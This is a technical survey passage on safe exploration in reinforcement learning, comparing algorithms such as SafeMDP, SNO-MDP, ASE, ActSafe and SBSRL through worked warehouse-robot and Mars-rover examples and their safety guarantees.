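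*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* shows that zero violation is possible here if the agent knows a safe baseline. If the costs could also change arbitrarily, the agent could not use past data to estimate the next episode's risk.

The lower bound of Zuo and Stradi shows how guaranteeing safety can reduce reward. Suppose the agent has 10,000 episodes, and a route's expected cost is either exactly at the budget or 0.01 above it. Estimates from $K$ episodes have an error of about $1/\sqrt{K}$, here 0.01, so the agent can't reliably tell which is true. To be safe, it must allow for the higher figure. If the safest alternative is 0.2 below the budget, the agent must use it with a probability $q$ that satisfies $0.01(1-q) \le 0.2q$, which means at least about 5% of the time. If the route was within the budget, the agent loses reward unnecessarily in these roughly 480 episodes.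 In general, the loss is proportional to $\sqrt{K}/\Delta_{\max}$, and no better learning method can remove it.

The second term in the bound, $1/(\Delta\,\Delta_{\max})$, arises because the agent doesn't know which actions are safe. Suppose one attractive action is far below the budget and another is over it, and the agent can't tell which is which. A policy that is safe whichever action is over budget can give the two a combined probability of only about $\Delta/\Delta_{\max}$, where $\Delta$ is the baseline's safety gap. The agent therefore gathers information slowly and has to spend most of its early episodes on the baseline.

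### When episodes start somewhere else

Expected cost is an average over starting states, so a guarantee for one distribution of starts may fail for another. In the earlier variant of the warehouse, half of the episodes began in a wing from which only the long route was open, and the robot could take the short route on 80% of its trips from the fork. If the wing closes and every episode begins at the fork, the robot's expected cost doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, even with the same policy and equally dangerous routes.

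Tercan and Ozay define a measure that separates the two ways in which such a policy can fall short. The violation is the amount by which the policy exceeds the budget. The regret is the gap between its reward and the best reward available if the budget were larger by that amount. After the wing closes, the robot exceeds its budget by 0.2 and earns 8.8. The best reward with a budget of 0.4 is also 8.8, so the policy is optimal for twice the actual budget. By this measure, it has a violation of 0.2 and no regret.

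Expected cost is linear in the starting probabilities, so an engineer who knows the policy's cost from each starting state can work out in advance which starting distributions satisfy the constraint. If a fraction $f$ of episodes begins at the fork, the robot's expected cost is $0.4f$, and the constraint holds as long as $f$ is at most one half.

A policy can also be made safe for every distribution of starting states if it meets the budget from each starting state separately. The robot would then take the short route on 40% of its trips from the fork, whether or not the wing was open. With the wing open, this reduces its average reward from 6.4 to 5.2, because unused budget from episodes that start in the wing can no longer be used in other episodes. Tercan and Ozay note that this requires solving a separate problem for each starting state, which is impractical when there are many.

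## Auxiliary planning problems that decide where to explore

An agent that never leaves its safe set may miss the best policy, which may lie outside the set. In the earlier example with a middle route, the warehouse robot got 6.0 per episode instead of 6.4 because it stopped collecting data on the short route. Expansion, which means gathering data to enlarge the safe set, would have prevented this.

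OptPess-LP encourages expansion with a reward bonus. Other methods solve an auxiliary planning problem to decide where the agent should gather data, or when it has gathered enough. The methods below were designed mainly for finite state spaces, and most require every state the agent enters to be safe, which is stricter than a limit on expected cost. ActSafe and SBSRL address expansion in continuous systems.

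### Why exploring inside the safe set falls short

Suppose part of the warehouse floor is a row of four cells. At each step the robot moves one cell left or right or stays where it is, and it earns the reward of the cell it ends up in. Some of the floor may be too weak to carry it. A sensor measures the spare strength $g$ of the floor under the robot, with some noise, and a cell is safe if $g \ge 0$. The robot starts out knowing that cells 1 to 3 are safe, and it has these estimates of the rewards:

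| Cell | Known to be safe? | Plausible reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 6 to 8 |
| 2 | yes | 1 to 3 |
| 3 | yes | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | no | up to 9 |

A robot confined to the first three cells and using an ordinary exploration method would soon settle in cell 1. It would have no reason to return to cell 3, where it could not earn more. But cell 3 is next to cell 4, and measuring the floor in cell 3 is the best way to find out whether cell 4 is safe. Wendl and colleagues note that an agent can enlarge its safe set with data from regions where its model predicts little reward.

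Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) faced a similar limit in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, where the agent knows the transition probabilities and has to learn only its running costs, such as energy use. The agent learns within one set of safe policies, which may give only a local optimum. It then rules out the policy it found, computes a new safe set and learns again. It can't allow every safe choice at once, because choices that are safe separately may be unsafe together. In the paper's example, the probability of reaching a bad state must be at most 30%. A policy can safely take either of two risky actions alone, but a policy that takes both reaches the bad state 36% of the time.

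### Planning the way back first

Most proofs about exploration assume ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that few physical systems have this property. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't return to the air by itself. They defined an exploration policy as safe if, when an operator recalls the agent at a random moment, some return policy would bring it back to its home state with probability at least $q$, which the user chooses.

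The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, only how likely it considers each possible model. Because it can't tell which model is true, it must use the same return policy for all of them. A way back may exist in every model, but the agent may not know which one to take. For example, if one of two unmarked doors leads home, the agent could choose the wrong one.

Planning the robot's way back using the average of the models is also unsafe. Suppose the robot has gone through a door that either opens at every push or never opens again, with equal probability. In the average model, each push has a 50% chance of working, so a robot that keeps pushing is certain to get out eventually, but the real robot has a 50% chance of being trapped.

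Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. They replaced the safety condition with a stricter one that an agent can check efficiently by solving two planning problems.

The return problem uses the average model $\bar P$. The agent earns 1 for reaching home, and at every step before that it receives a correction that is zero or negative:

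$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \bar P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

The expectation is over the possible models. The correction is zero where the models all agree and becomes more negative as they differ more. The best total from state $s$, written $v(s)$, is then a lower bound on the probability of getting home from there. For the door, $\sigma = -0.5$, so pushing is worth $v = -0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5v$, which gives $v = 0$. The true probability is 0.5, so the bound is valid but very loose. In their grid experiments, Moldovan and Abbeel found the correction was twice as large as necessary. Halving it for the door gives $v = 0.5$, which matches the true probability.

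The exploration problem maximises reward plus a bonus for visiting poorly known places, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big((1-\gamma)\,v(s_t) + \gamma\,\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] \ge q.$$

A recall comes at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, so the first term measures the agent's chance of getting home from wherever it is when recalled. The second term accounts for uncertainty about the outward journey. The return problem is unconstrained, but the exploration problem is a constrained Markov decision process, which the agent solves with the linear programme from the introduction. The solutions often included random choices that made the agent wander, so Moldovan and Abbeel had it take the safest of the actions the solution proposed.

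The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, modelled from real terrain data. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to leave. Progress was measured by the reduction in the entropy of the rover's height map, which represents its uncertainty about the terrain.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
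|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety constraint learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with a constraint of 0.98 applied to the average model did no better. This is good evidence that returnability can help exploration itself when some mistakes are permanent, though it comes from one map.

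The method is slow because the agent replans after every step. At 5.9 seconds per step, a run of 15,000 steps takes about a day on a grid of only 5,000 cells. The guarantee also allows each new plan a 2% chance of failure, so the risk over the whole run can be much higher.

### Growing a set of safe, returnable states

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) avoids the large linear programme by assuming that each action in a given state leads to a single, known next state. Only the safety of the states is unknown. Whether the agent can return from a state is then a yes-or-no question, which it can answer with a simple search.

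Their algorithm, SafeMDP, models the safety measure $g$ with a Gaussian process, which gives every state $s$ a lower bound $l(s)$ and an upper bound $u(s)$. It also assumes that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The agent adds a new state $s$ to its safe set if the state passes three tests:

1. Some state $s'$ already in the set has $l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between the two states and $h$ is the safety limit.
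2. The agent can reach $s$ in one step from the set.
3. The agent can return from $s$ to the set through states that pass the first test.

In the row of cells, $h = 0$. Suppose $L = 1$ per cell and the floor strength of cell 3 is known to lie between 0.4 and 1.6. The lower bound doesn't certify cell 4, since $0.4 - 1$ is negative, but the upper bound would, since $1.6 - 1 = 0.6$. Cell 3 is therefore an expander, Turchetta and colleagues' term for a safe state where a favourable measurement could certify a new one. The agent always travels to the expander with the widest interval, by the shortest path inside the safe set, and measures there. If further measurements raise cell 3's lower bound to 1.1, cell 4 passes the first test. It also passes the third, because the robot can step back to cell 3. If cell 4 were at the bottom of a ledge the robot couldn't climb, it would fail the third test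 however strong its floor.

The theorem guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the agent never enters an unsafe state and that after finitely many measurements its set contains every state that any algorithm could certify safely from the same start, up to a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$. The number of measurements needed grows with the size of the safe region and with $1/\epsilon^2$, and is larger if $g$ can change quickly from place to place.

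Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a hill too steep to climb and a crater with no way out. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe action. Each part of the method seems necessary, at least on this terrain. Without the returnability test, the rover quickly reached a place with no safe path onward. Without a safety limit, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. When it measured the most uncertain safe place instead of the most uncertain expander, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

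The regularity assumptions are more questionable. If the floor strength could change by 2 per cell, a reading of 1.1 in cell 3 would be compatible with −0.9 in cell 4, and the robot could fall through a floor it had certified as safe. An engineer must choose $L$ and the settings of the Gaussian process before the robot explores, and in the Mars test they needed tuning.

The test also used far narrower intervals than the theorem requires. The half-width is $\sqrt{\beta}$ standard deviations, and Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2 to show that less cautious settings could be safe in practice. With $\delta = 0.05$, the theorem's formula gives intervals several hundred times as wide by the end of the run, so wide that the rover could have certified almost nothing as safe.

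SafeMDP also ignores reward. It would keep measuring cell 3 until it had certified cell 4 or reached the desired accuracy, even if cell 4 was worthless to the robot.

### Deciding when the safe set is large enough

*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) added a reward to maximize, which SafeMDP lacks. Its algorithm, SNO-MDP, first expands the safe set much as SafeMDP does. It then stops expanding and searches for the best policy inside the set, using optimistic reward estimates from a second Gaussian process. Separating the stages lets the agent ignore uncertainty about safety once the set is fixed.

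Full expansion can take a very long time, so Wachi and Sui devised an early-stopping test called ES². It uses two versions of the safe set. The pessimistic set $\mathcal{X}^-$ contains the certified states, as in SafeMDP. The optimistic set $\mathcal{X}^+$ applies the same three tests with upper bounds in place of lower ones, so it contains every state that might still turn out to be safe. The agent then solves an extra decision problem on the optimistic set with the reward

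$$r'(s) = \begin{cases} \text{lowest plausible reward of } s & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{X}^-,\\ \text{highest plausible reward of } s & \text{if } s \in \mathcal{X}^+ \text{ but not } \mathcal{X}^-. \end{cases}$$

These rewards make leaving the certified set as attractive as the data allow. If the best policy still never leaves the set when it starts from any certified state, expansion stops, because entering an uncertified state wouldn't be worthwhile even if that state were safe and as rewarding as possible. The agent solves this problem only in planning and never has to follow the resulting policy into an uncertified state.

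In the row of cells, the extra problem gives rewards of 6, 1 and 1 to the certified cells and a reward of 9 to cell 4. Let the discount factor be 0.9, so that earning $x$ at every step from now on is worth $10x$. Staying in cell 1 is worth 60. Going from cell 1 to cell 4 and staying there is worth

$$1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 90 = 74.8,$$

so the robot keeps expanding. As it measures rewards nearby, its upper bound for cell 4 falls, and it repeats the test:

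| Highest plausible reward of cell 4 | From cell 1: remain inside | From cell 1: go to cell 4 and stay | From cell 3: remain inside | From cell 3: go to cell 4 and stay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 74.8 | 55 | 90 | keep expanding |
| 7 | 60 | 58.6 | 55 | 70 | keep expanding |
| 5 | 60 | 42.4 | 55 | 50 | stop |

A robot that walks from cell 3 back to cell 1 and stays there has a value of 55. With an upper bound of 7, a robot in cell 1 would no longer make the trip to cell 4, but a robot already in cell 3 would, so the test fails. Expansion stops once the bound is below 5.5, even if the robot doesn't yet know whether cell 4 is safe. Expansion also stops if floor measurements certify cell 4 first, because the whole row is then inside the set.

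With high probability, SNO-MDP never enters an unsafe state. Wachi and Sui also prove that its policy after expansion is close to the best safe policy, whether or not expansion stops early. The bound on the gap between the two policies depends on how uncertain the rewards still are when expansion ends, so stopping sooner weakens the guarantee.

The algorithm makes this weakness worse because, after stopping, the agent looks for reward only in states that the extra problem's policy would enter from some certified state. In the last row of the table, these are cells 1 and 2. Suppose cell 3's plausible rewards had ranged from 1 to 11 and its true reward was 10. The extra problem would be the same, since it uses only the lower bound of 1, and the robot would get at most 8 per step in cell 1 instead of returning to cell 3, which is certified and has a higher reward. Searching the whole certified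 set would avoid this without reducing safety.

ES² is also slow to stop because it assumes every uncertain state will turn out to be safe. A second version, P-ES², multiplies the value of entering a state by the probability that it is safe. As the formula is written, that factor applies again at every step the agent spends there. With an upper bound of 7, cell 4 would have to be about 97% likely to be safe before the robot continued expanding. P-ES² has no guarantee of near-optimal reward.

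On a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain with an invented reward, the methods earned these shares of what an agent with full knowledge earned:

| Method | Share of full-knowledge reward |
|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP, an earlier reward-seeking method | 0.59 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 |

None of them took an unsafe action, there or on randomly generated 20-by-20 grids. The score includes reward earned during expansion, so it reflects how much reward an agent loses by mapping places it doesn't need. Like Turchetta and colleagues, Wachi and Sui used fixed, narrow confidence intervals, so their theorems don't strictly apply to these runs.

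### Learning from similar situations

Both of these methods assume that the agent knows exactly where each action leads. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) drops that assumption. The agent knows the rewards, including the negative rewards that mark dangerous actions, but must learn the transition probabilities. It must also avoid irrecoverable states, such as that of a tightrope walker who has lost balance but not yet fallen.

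A tightrope walker could practise on an identical rope a few feet off the ground. Roderick and colleagues formalise this with analogies. For any two state-action pairs, the designer supplies a mapping between their next states and a limit $\Delta$ on how much their transition probabilities can differ, summed over those next states. A step on the practice rope corresponds to the same step on the high rope, with $\Delta = 0$ if the ropes behave identically. If the agent has estimated the first pair's probabilities to within $\epsilon$, it knows the second pair's to within $\epsilon + \Delta$ without having tried that pair.

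Before taking an action, the agent must know every state it could lead to. Shi and colleagues supplied this information in advance, but here the agent learns it, assuming that every possible transition has probability at least $\tau$. Once the error in the estimated transition probabilities is small enough compared with $\tau$, a next state that never occurs in the data must be impossible. The agent then certifies a group of new state-action pairs if it can reach them from the safe set, can return to that set, and can't land in a state with no certified action.

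The algorithm, ASE (analogous safe-state exploration), solves three planning problems, which share the same states and transitions but have different reward functions:

- **Goal problem.** The agent finds the best policy under the most favourable plausible transitions. If everything this policy might do is already certified, the agent follows it.
- **Exploration problem.** If some of the goal policy's actions are uncertified, the agent looks for certified actions that are analogous to them, or to the actions it would need on the way back. It goes and tries those. If no certified action could supply the missing information, it treats the uncertified action as unsafe and plans a new goal policy without it.
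- **Switching problem.** When exploration has certified the goal policy, the agent may be far from that policy's path. The switching policy takes it back there through the safe set.

The walker's goal policy crosses the high rope. Since that crossing isn't certified as safe, the exploration policy sends the walker to the practice rope. After enough practice, the switching policy leads the walker back to the start of the high rope. The agent practises only the skills the goal requires, whereas SafeMDP would expand its safe set in every direction.

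With probability at least $1-\delta$, ASE never takes a dangerous action, even in an endless run, and it does noticeably worse than the best safe policy on at most a polynomial number of steps. This guarantee is much stronger than safety with high probability at each step, under which a long enough run will almost certainly include a failure.

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE on a grid of five islands separated by dangerous cells, and in a platform game with sand, ice and concrete surfaces. ASE and the other safe methods never reached an unsafe state. MBIE, an optimistic algorithm that also seeks the goal but ignores safety, reached an average of 85 unsafe states in the grid and 83 in the game. R-Max, which explores exhaustively, averaged 5,016 and 542. ASE also took far fewer poor actions than a version of itself that expanded the safe set in all directions. The theorem doesn't cover this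 benefit, so the evidence for it comes from these two small environments.

The assumptions are again demanding. Whenever a safe action lies just outside the current set, there must be a route back from it on which every action has a close analogue inside the set. A tightrope walker with no practice rope would fail this condition, as would one whose high rope sways differently in the wind from the practice rope. Roderick and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an agent that can't extend its safe set may act suboptimally forever.

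The amount of data needed can also be a problem. With 100 states, $\tau = 0.1$, a perfect analogy and a one-in-a-million chance of error per interval, their formula requires about 16,600 trials of an action before the agent can rule out next states it hasn't seen. Adding the analogous action to the safe set requires an error bound half as large, which takes about 66,500 trials.

### Random moves and the cost of planning

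*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) also tries to combine random transitions with a specific goal. The agent chooses to measure at certified states that are uncertain and close to promising targets outside the certified set. It plans a path from which it can return safely despite random transitions, and replans when the next step would take it to a state from which it can't return.

Another 2026 method, SEE, uses an uncertain model that lists the transitions the agent can't yet rule out. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes how a better model enlarges the region where the agent can operate safely, and how data from a larger region improve the model. SEE alternates between enlarging the region and improving the model until it can do neither. In SEE's exact form, the safe region and the model's certainty can only increase.

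Finding the least uncertain model is equivalent to the clique problem, which is NP-hard. The practical version therefore removes only transitions that pass a simpler test. This test takes polynomial time but may leave some uncertainty that the data could have eliminated. The practical version violated no constraints on classic control tasks.

Wendl and colleagues object for a different reason to methods that require the agent to first learn an auxiliary policy unrelated to its task. They consider this a waste of computation and exploration. Some of the theory behind these methods also covers only the final policy, so the agent may earn very little reward while it learns. SOOPER instead adds an expansion bonus to the task reward and solves a single planning problem.

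## Pessimism with learned models of continuous systems

A race car's position and speed vary continuously, so the car almost never returns to exactly the same state. If the agent counted visits to each state, nearly every count would be zero and its confidence intervals would never narrow. The agent instead has to predict an action's effect from what happened in similar states. To stay within a cost budget, it also needs a reliable bound on the error of those predictions.

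The usual model of such a system is

$$s_{h+1} = f(s_h,a_h) + w_h,$$

where the dynamics $f$ are an unknown function and $w_h$ is random noise. The theory normally assumes that the agent knows the reward and cost of every state and action, so it only has to learn where its actions lead.

### Error bars for the dynamics

Turchetta and colleagues used a Gaussian process to estimate how safe each place was. A Gaussian process can also estimate the dynamics, with a separate process for each of the $D$ state variables. The engineer supplies a prior guess $\mu_0(z)$ for the outcome of each state-action pair $z = (s,a)$, perhaps from a simulator, and a kernel $k(z,z')$, which sets how closely the outcomes of two pairs should be related. After the agent has tried some pairs and observed the outcomes $y$, its estimate and variance for one state variable are

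$$\mu_n(z) = \mu_0(z) + \mathbf{k}(z)^{\top}(K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}(y - \boldsymbol{\mu}_0),$$

$$\sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}(z)^{\top}(K + \sigma_w^2 I)^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}(z).$$

Here $\mathbf{k}(z)$ lists the kernel values between $z$ and the tried pairs, $K$ holds the kernel values among the tried pairs, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_0$ lists the prior guesses for those pairs, and $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the noise.

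Suppose the warehouse robot has to learn how far it slides when it brakes. The prior standard deviation of the sliding distance is 1 metre, the noise is 0.1 metres, and the squared-exponential kernel has a length scale of about 0.5 metres per second. One test at 2 metres per second reduces the standard deviation at that speed to 0.1 metres. At 2.5 metres per second it falls only to 0.8, and at 3.5 it stays at almost 1. The formula for $\sigma_n$ uses the tested speeds but not the measured distances, so the robot can calculate before a test how much the test would reduce its uncertainty.

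The truth can easily lie more than one standard deviation from the estimate, so the safety proofs use bands of $\beta_n$ standard deviations. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the multiplier

$$\beta_n = B + \sqrt{2\big(\Gamma_{nH} + 1 + \ln(D/\delta)\big)},$$

for episodes of $H$ steps. The number $B$ limits how far the true dynamics may depart from the prior guess, and abrupt changes count as larger departures. The engineer has to know it in advance. The maximum information gain $\Gamma_N$ is the most that $N$ observations could reveal about the dynamics:

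$$\Gamma_N = \max \tfrac{1}{2} \ln\det\big(I + K/\sigma_w^2\big),$$

where the maximum is over all choices of $N$ state-action pairs. It measures how hard the dynamics are to learn. Take $B = 1$, $D = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and the same noise and prior standard deviation. If every pair's outcome revealed every other's, 100 observations would give a gain of 4.6 and a multiplier of about 5. If no pair's outcome revealed anything about another's, the gain would be 231 and the multiplier about 23. For the squared-exponential kernel, $\Gamma_N$ grows only like a power of $\ln N$, so the bands still narrow as data accumulate.

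### Calibrated models and neural ensembles

The safety proofs need a well-calibrated model. This means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|f_j(z) - \mu_{n,j}(z)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(z)$$

for every state variable $j$, every state-action pair $z$ and every episode $n$ at once. The plausible models are all the functions inside these bands. In ordinary forecasting, calibration often means something weaker, namely that 95% intervals contain the true value about 95% of the time. That isn't enough here. A planner searches for policies that look good in the model, and this search can lead it straight to the 5% of cases where the model is wrong.

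A Gaussian process is well calibrated if the true dynamics fit the kernel and the bound $B$. If the kernel is designed for grip that changes gradually but the floor has a patch of oil, the bands may not contain the true dynamics, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Gaussian processes also become slow on large problems, because their computation grows with the cube of the number of observations. An ensemble of neural networks is the common substitute. The programmer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then uses the average of their predictions as $\mu_n$ and the spread as $\sigma_n$.

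The spread tends to be large where data are scarce, but nothing guarantees this. If none of five networks was trained on data from a wet floor, all five may predict normal grip there. The spread is then close to zero, and multiplying it by $\beta_n$ still gives a narrow band around the wrong prediction. Engineers can recalibrate an ensemble by stretching its bands until they cover the right share of some test data, but this checks only the kinds of states in the test data.

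The problem is worst at the start of training. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) states that it is impractical to keep an agent safe with a randomly initialised network and no other prior knowledge. In the paper's neural-network experiments, the agents first collect 200,000 steps of data, and violations during this period don't count against them. A real system would have to collect these data under supervision or in some other protected setting.

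### Why the worst case is hard to find

With a calibrated model, a policy is safe with high probability if it stays within the budget under the worst plausible dynamics:

$$\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_n$ is the set of plausible models. The difficulty is that this maximum is over functions. Any plausible function has the form $\mu_n + \beta_n \eta\,\sigma_n$, where $\eta(s,a)$ lies between −1 and 1 for each state variable. To find the worst one, the agent has to find the most harmful $\eta$ in every state, as if an opponent were steering the model's errors. That is a control problem about as hard as the original one, and the agent would have to solve it again for every policy it considers. For nonlinear dynamics in continuous spaces this is intractable in general.

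### Adding uncertainty to the cost

Wendl and colleagues avoid the search by adding a multiple of the model's uncertainty to the cost. The justification comes from comparing a policy's cost in the true dynamics $f$ with its cost in the average model $\mu_n$. Let $V_{h+1}(s)$ be the expected cost from step $h+1$ onwards if the agent is in state $s$ and the true dynamics apply. Replacing one model with the other a single step at a time gives

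$$J_c(\pi,f) - J_c(\pi,\mu_n) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_n}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(V_{h+1}(f(s_h,a_h)+w_h) - V_{h+1}(\mu_n(s_h,a_h)+w_h)\big)\Big].$$

Each term compares two next states, one from each model, followed by the true dynamics for the rest of the episode. If the noise is Gaussian, the two next states have bell-shaped distributions of the same width whose centres are $\|f - \mu_n\|$ apart. When the centres are close compared with $\sigma_w$, the distributions overlap almost completely. The remaining cost is between 0 and $H C_{\max}$, where $C_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a step, so its average differs by at most $H C_{\max}\|f-\mu_n\|/\sigma_w$ between the two. Calibration limits $\|f - \mu_n\|$ to $\beta_n\|\sigma_n\|$. Adding up the steps gives

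$$J_c(\pi,f) \le \mathbb{E}_{\mu_n}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \big(c(s_h,a_h) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_h,a_h)\|\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{H\,C_{\max}\,\beta_n}{\sigma_w}.$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary expected cost in a single model, so a standard algorithm can estimate it. The bound holds for every plausible model because the argument relies only on $f$ lying within the bands.

The factor $H$ appears because one wrong prediction can put the agent in a state where every later step incurs a cost. In a discounted problem, the cost after the next step is at most $\gamma C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the constant that Wendl and colleagues derive contains $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ instead. This is 9 for $\gamma = 0.9$, 99 for 0.99 and 999 for 0.999. The penalty also applies at every step, so for a fixed uncertainty per step, the total penalty grows with the square of the horizon.

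The resulting constant $\lambda$ is very large. For example, it is 5,000 with 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and a multiplier $\beta_n$ of 5. If the policy has one unit of budget to spare for the penalty, the average standard deviation along its path must be below 0.000002. That takes about 2.5 billion measurements near every state on the path. The theorem does not cover the far smaller penalty that a usable algorithm needs.

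Oddly, the bound also gets worse as the system becomes less noisy, since narrower distributions overlap less. An alternative proof assumes that small differences between states have small effects on the dynamics, the costs and the policy. Small errors can then multiply from step to step, and Vignola and colleagues point out that the amount of data required grows exponentially with the horizon.

### ActSafe explores first and optimises later

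ActSafe is built around the exact worst-case constraint. It has two stages. For the first $n^*$ episodes it ignores reward and runs the policy with the most model uncertainty along its path,

$$\max_{\pi}\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\|\sigma_n(s_h,a_h)\|\Big],$$

among the policies that the pessimistic constraint allows. Data from uncertain parts of the safe set narrow the bands there, and more policies then pass the test. In the second stage the agent maximises reward under the same constraint.

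The warehouse robot described earlier abandoned the short route for the middle one. An agent that ignores reward would keep taking the short route as often as the constraint permits, because that is where it has something to learn.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode in both stages stays within the budget on expected cost. They also prove that the policy found after the first stage is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy the agent could certify through a given number of expansions. This second result limits only the final policy's shortfall, so the agent may earn almost nothing during the first stage.

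The exploratory stage can be long because the formula for $n^*$ grows at least as fast as $H^6/\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the episode length requires at least 64 times as many exploratory episodes. If the designers know the total number of episodes $K$, they can choose $\varepsilon$ to balance the loss in the two stages. Ignoring the slow growth of $\beta_n$ and $\Gamma_N$, the total loss is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2 + K\varepsilon$, which is smallest when $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $K^{-1/3}$. Regret therefore grows like $K^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{K}$ for DOPE in finite problems.

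The experiments replace the exact worst case with an approximation from offline reinforcement learning. With Gaussian processes, ActSafe explored for ten episodes on two standard tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, and incurred no cost. A version that planned with only the average model violated the constraints on both tasks, as did an exploration method with no safety constraint. ActSafe's final reward was lower than theirs because the pessimistic constraint ruled out some good policies.

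With neural networks and camera images, ActSafe had far fewer violations than the other methods on Safety Gym navigation tasks after the initial data collection. LAMBDA, an earlier method, earned slightly more reward but incurred a much higher safety cost. The exploratory stage mattered most when the agent received a reward only for reaching the goal. On three such tasks, ActSafe did much better than an agent that maximised reward from the start, though it exceeded the budget once.

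### Checking the constraint on sampled models

Vignola and colleagues wanted an algorithm whose safety proof covers the calculation it actually performs. Their method, SBSRL (sampling-based safe reinforcement learning), draws $M$ complete dynamics functions at random from the Gaussian process before learning begins. The policy has to meet a slightly reduced budget in every one of them:

$$J_c(\pi, f^i) \le d - \Delta_\zeta \quad\text{for } i = 1,\dots,M, \qquad \Delta_\zeta = \zeta\sqrt{D}\,\frac{H^2 C_{\max}}{\sigma_w}.$$

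If any one sample is within $\zeta$ of the true dynamics everywhere, then by the same argument as for the uncertainty penalty, the true cost exceeds the cost in that sample by at most $\Delta_\zeta$, so the true cost is at most $d$. The agent doesn't need to know which sample this is. As data accumulate, SBSRL clips every sample to the current confidence bands. If the model is calibrated, clipping cannot move a sample further from the true dynamics.

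For the two-route robot, suppose that five sampled models give collision probabilities of 0.35, 0.40, 0.44, 0.48 and 0.53 on the short route, and ignore the small reduction in the budget. A robot that plans with the average, 0.44, takes the short route on 45% of trips. The true probability is 0.5, so its expected cost is 0.23, above the budget of 0.2. A robot that has to stay within the budget under all five models can take the short route on only 38% of trips, at a true expected cost of 0.19. The guarantee depends on having enough samples, because without the 0.53 sample this robot would take the short route on 42% of trips and slightly exceed the budget.

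If a random function is close enough to the truth with probability at least $p$, all $M$ of them miss with probability at most $(1-p)^M$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)}, \qquad p = \exp\Big(-D\big(\tfrac{1}{2}B^2 + \varphi(\zeta)\big)\Big).$$

Here $e^{-\varphi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function with mean zero stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. The term $B^2/2$ allows for the distance between the truth and the prior guess. Since a sample has to be close in every state variable at once, $D$ multiplies the exponent. With $B = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varphi(\zeta) = 3$, the numbers are:

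| State variables | Samples required |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98 |
| 2 | about 3,300 |
| 4 | about 3.6 million |
| 7 | about 130 billion |

Even these figures are probably too low. The reduction $\Delta_\zeta$ has to be smaller than the baseline's safety gap under the prior models, because otherwise there may be no policy that qualifies at the start. With one state variable, 100 steps, a gap of 1, a maximum cost of 1 per step and noise of 0.1, $\zeta$ has to be below 0.00001. A random function would almost never match the true function that closely over the whole state space, so $\varphi(\zeta)$ would be far above 3. A larger $\zeta$ requires fewer samples but wastes more of the budget.

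Vignola and colleagues call their formula a conservative worst case and found that far fewer samples were enough. With Gaussian processes they used 30 samples, chosen to match the amount of computation ActSafe needs. The ensemble version, which uses five networks, has no such formula, and they describe it as a heuristic that their theorems don't cover.

### Exploration as a constraint

The designer of an exploration bonus has to choose its weight, and a poor choice makes the agent explore irrelevant places or stop too soon. SBSRL instead maximises the estimated reward while requiring a minimum amount of uncertainty along the path:

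$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu_n}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \|\sigma_n(s_h,a_h)\|\Big] \ge u_n.$$

The constraint has no effect if the policy with the highest reward is already informative enough. If no safe policy is informative enough, exploration ends, because the agent is now fairly certain about everything it is allowed to do.

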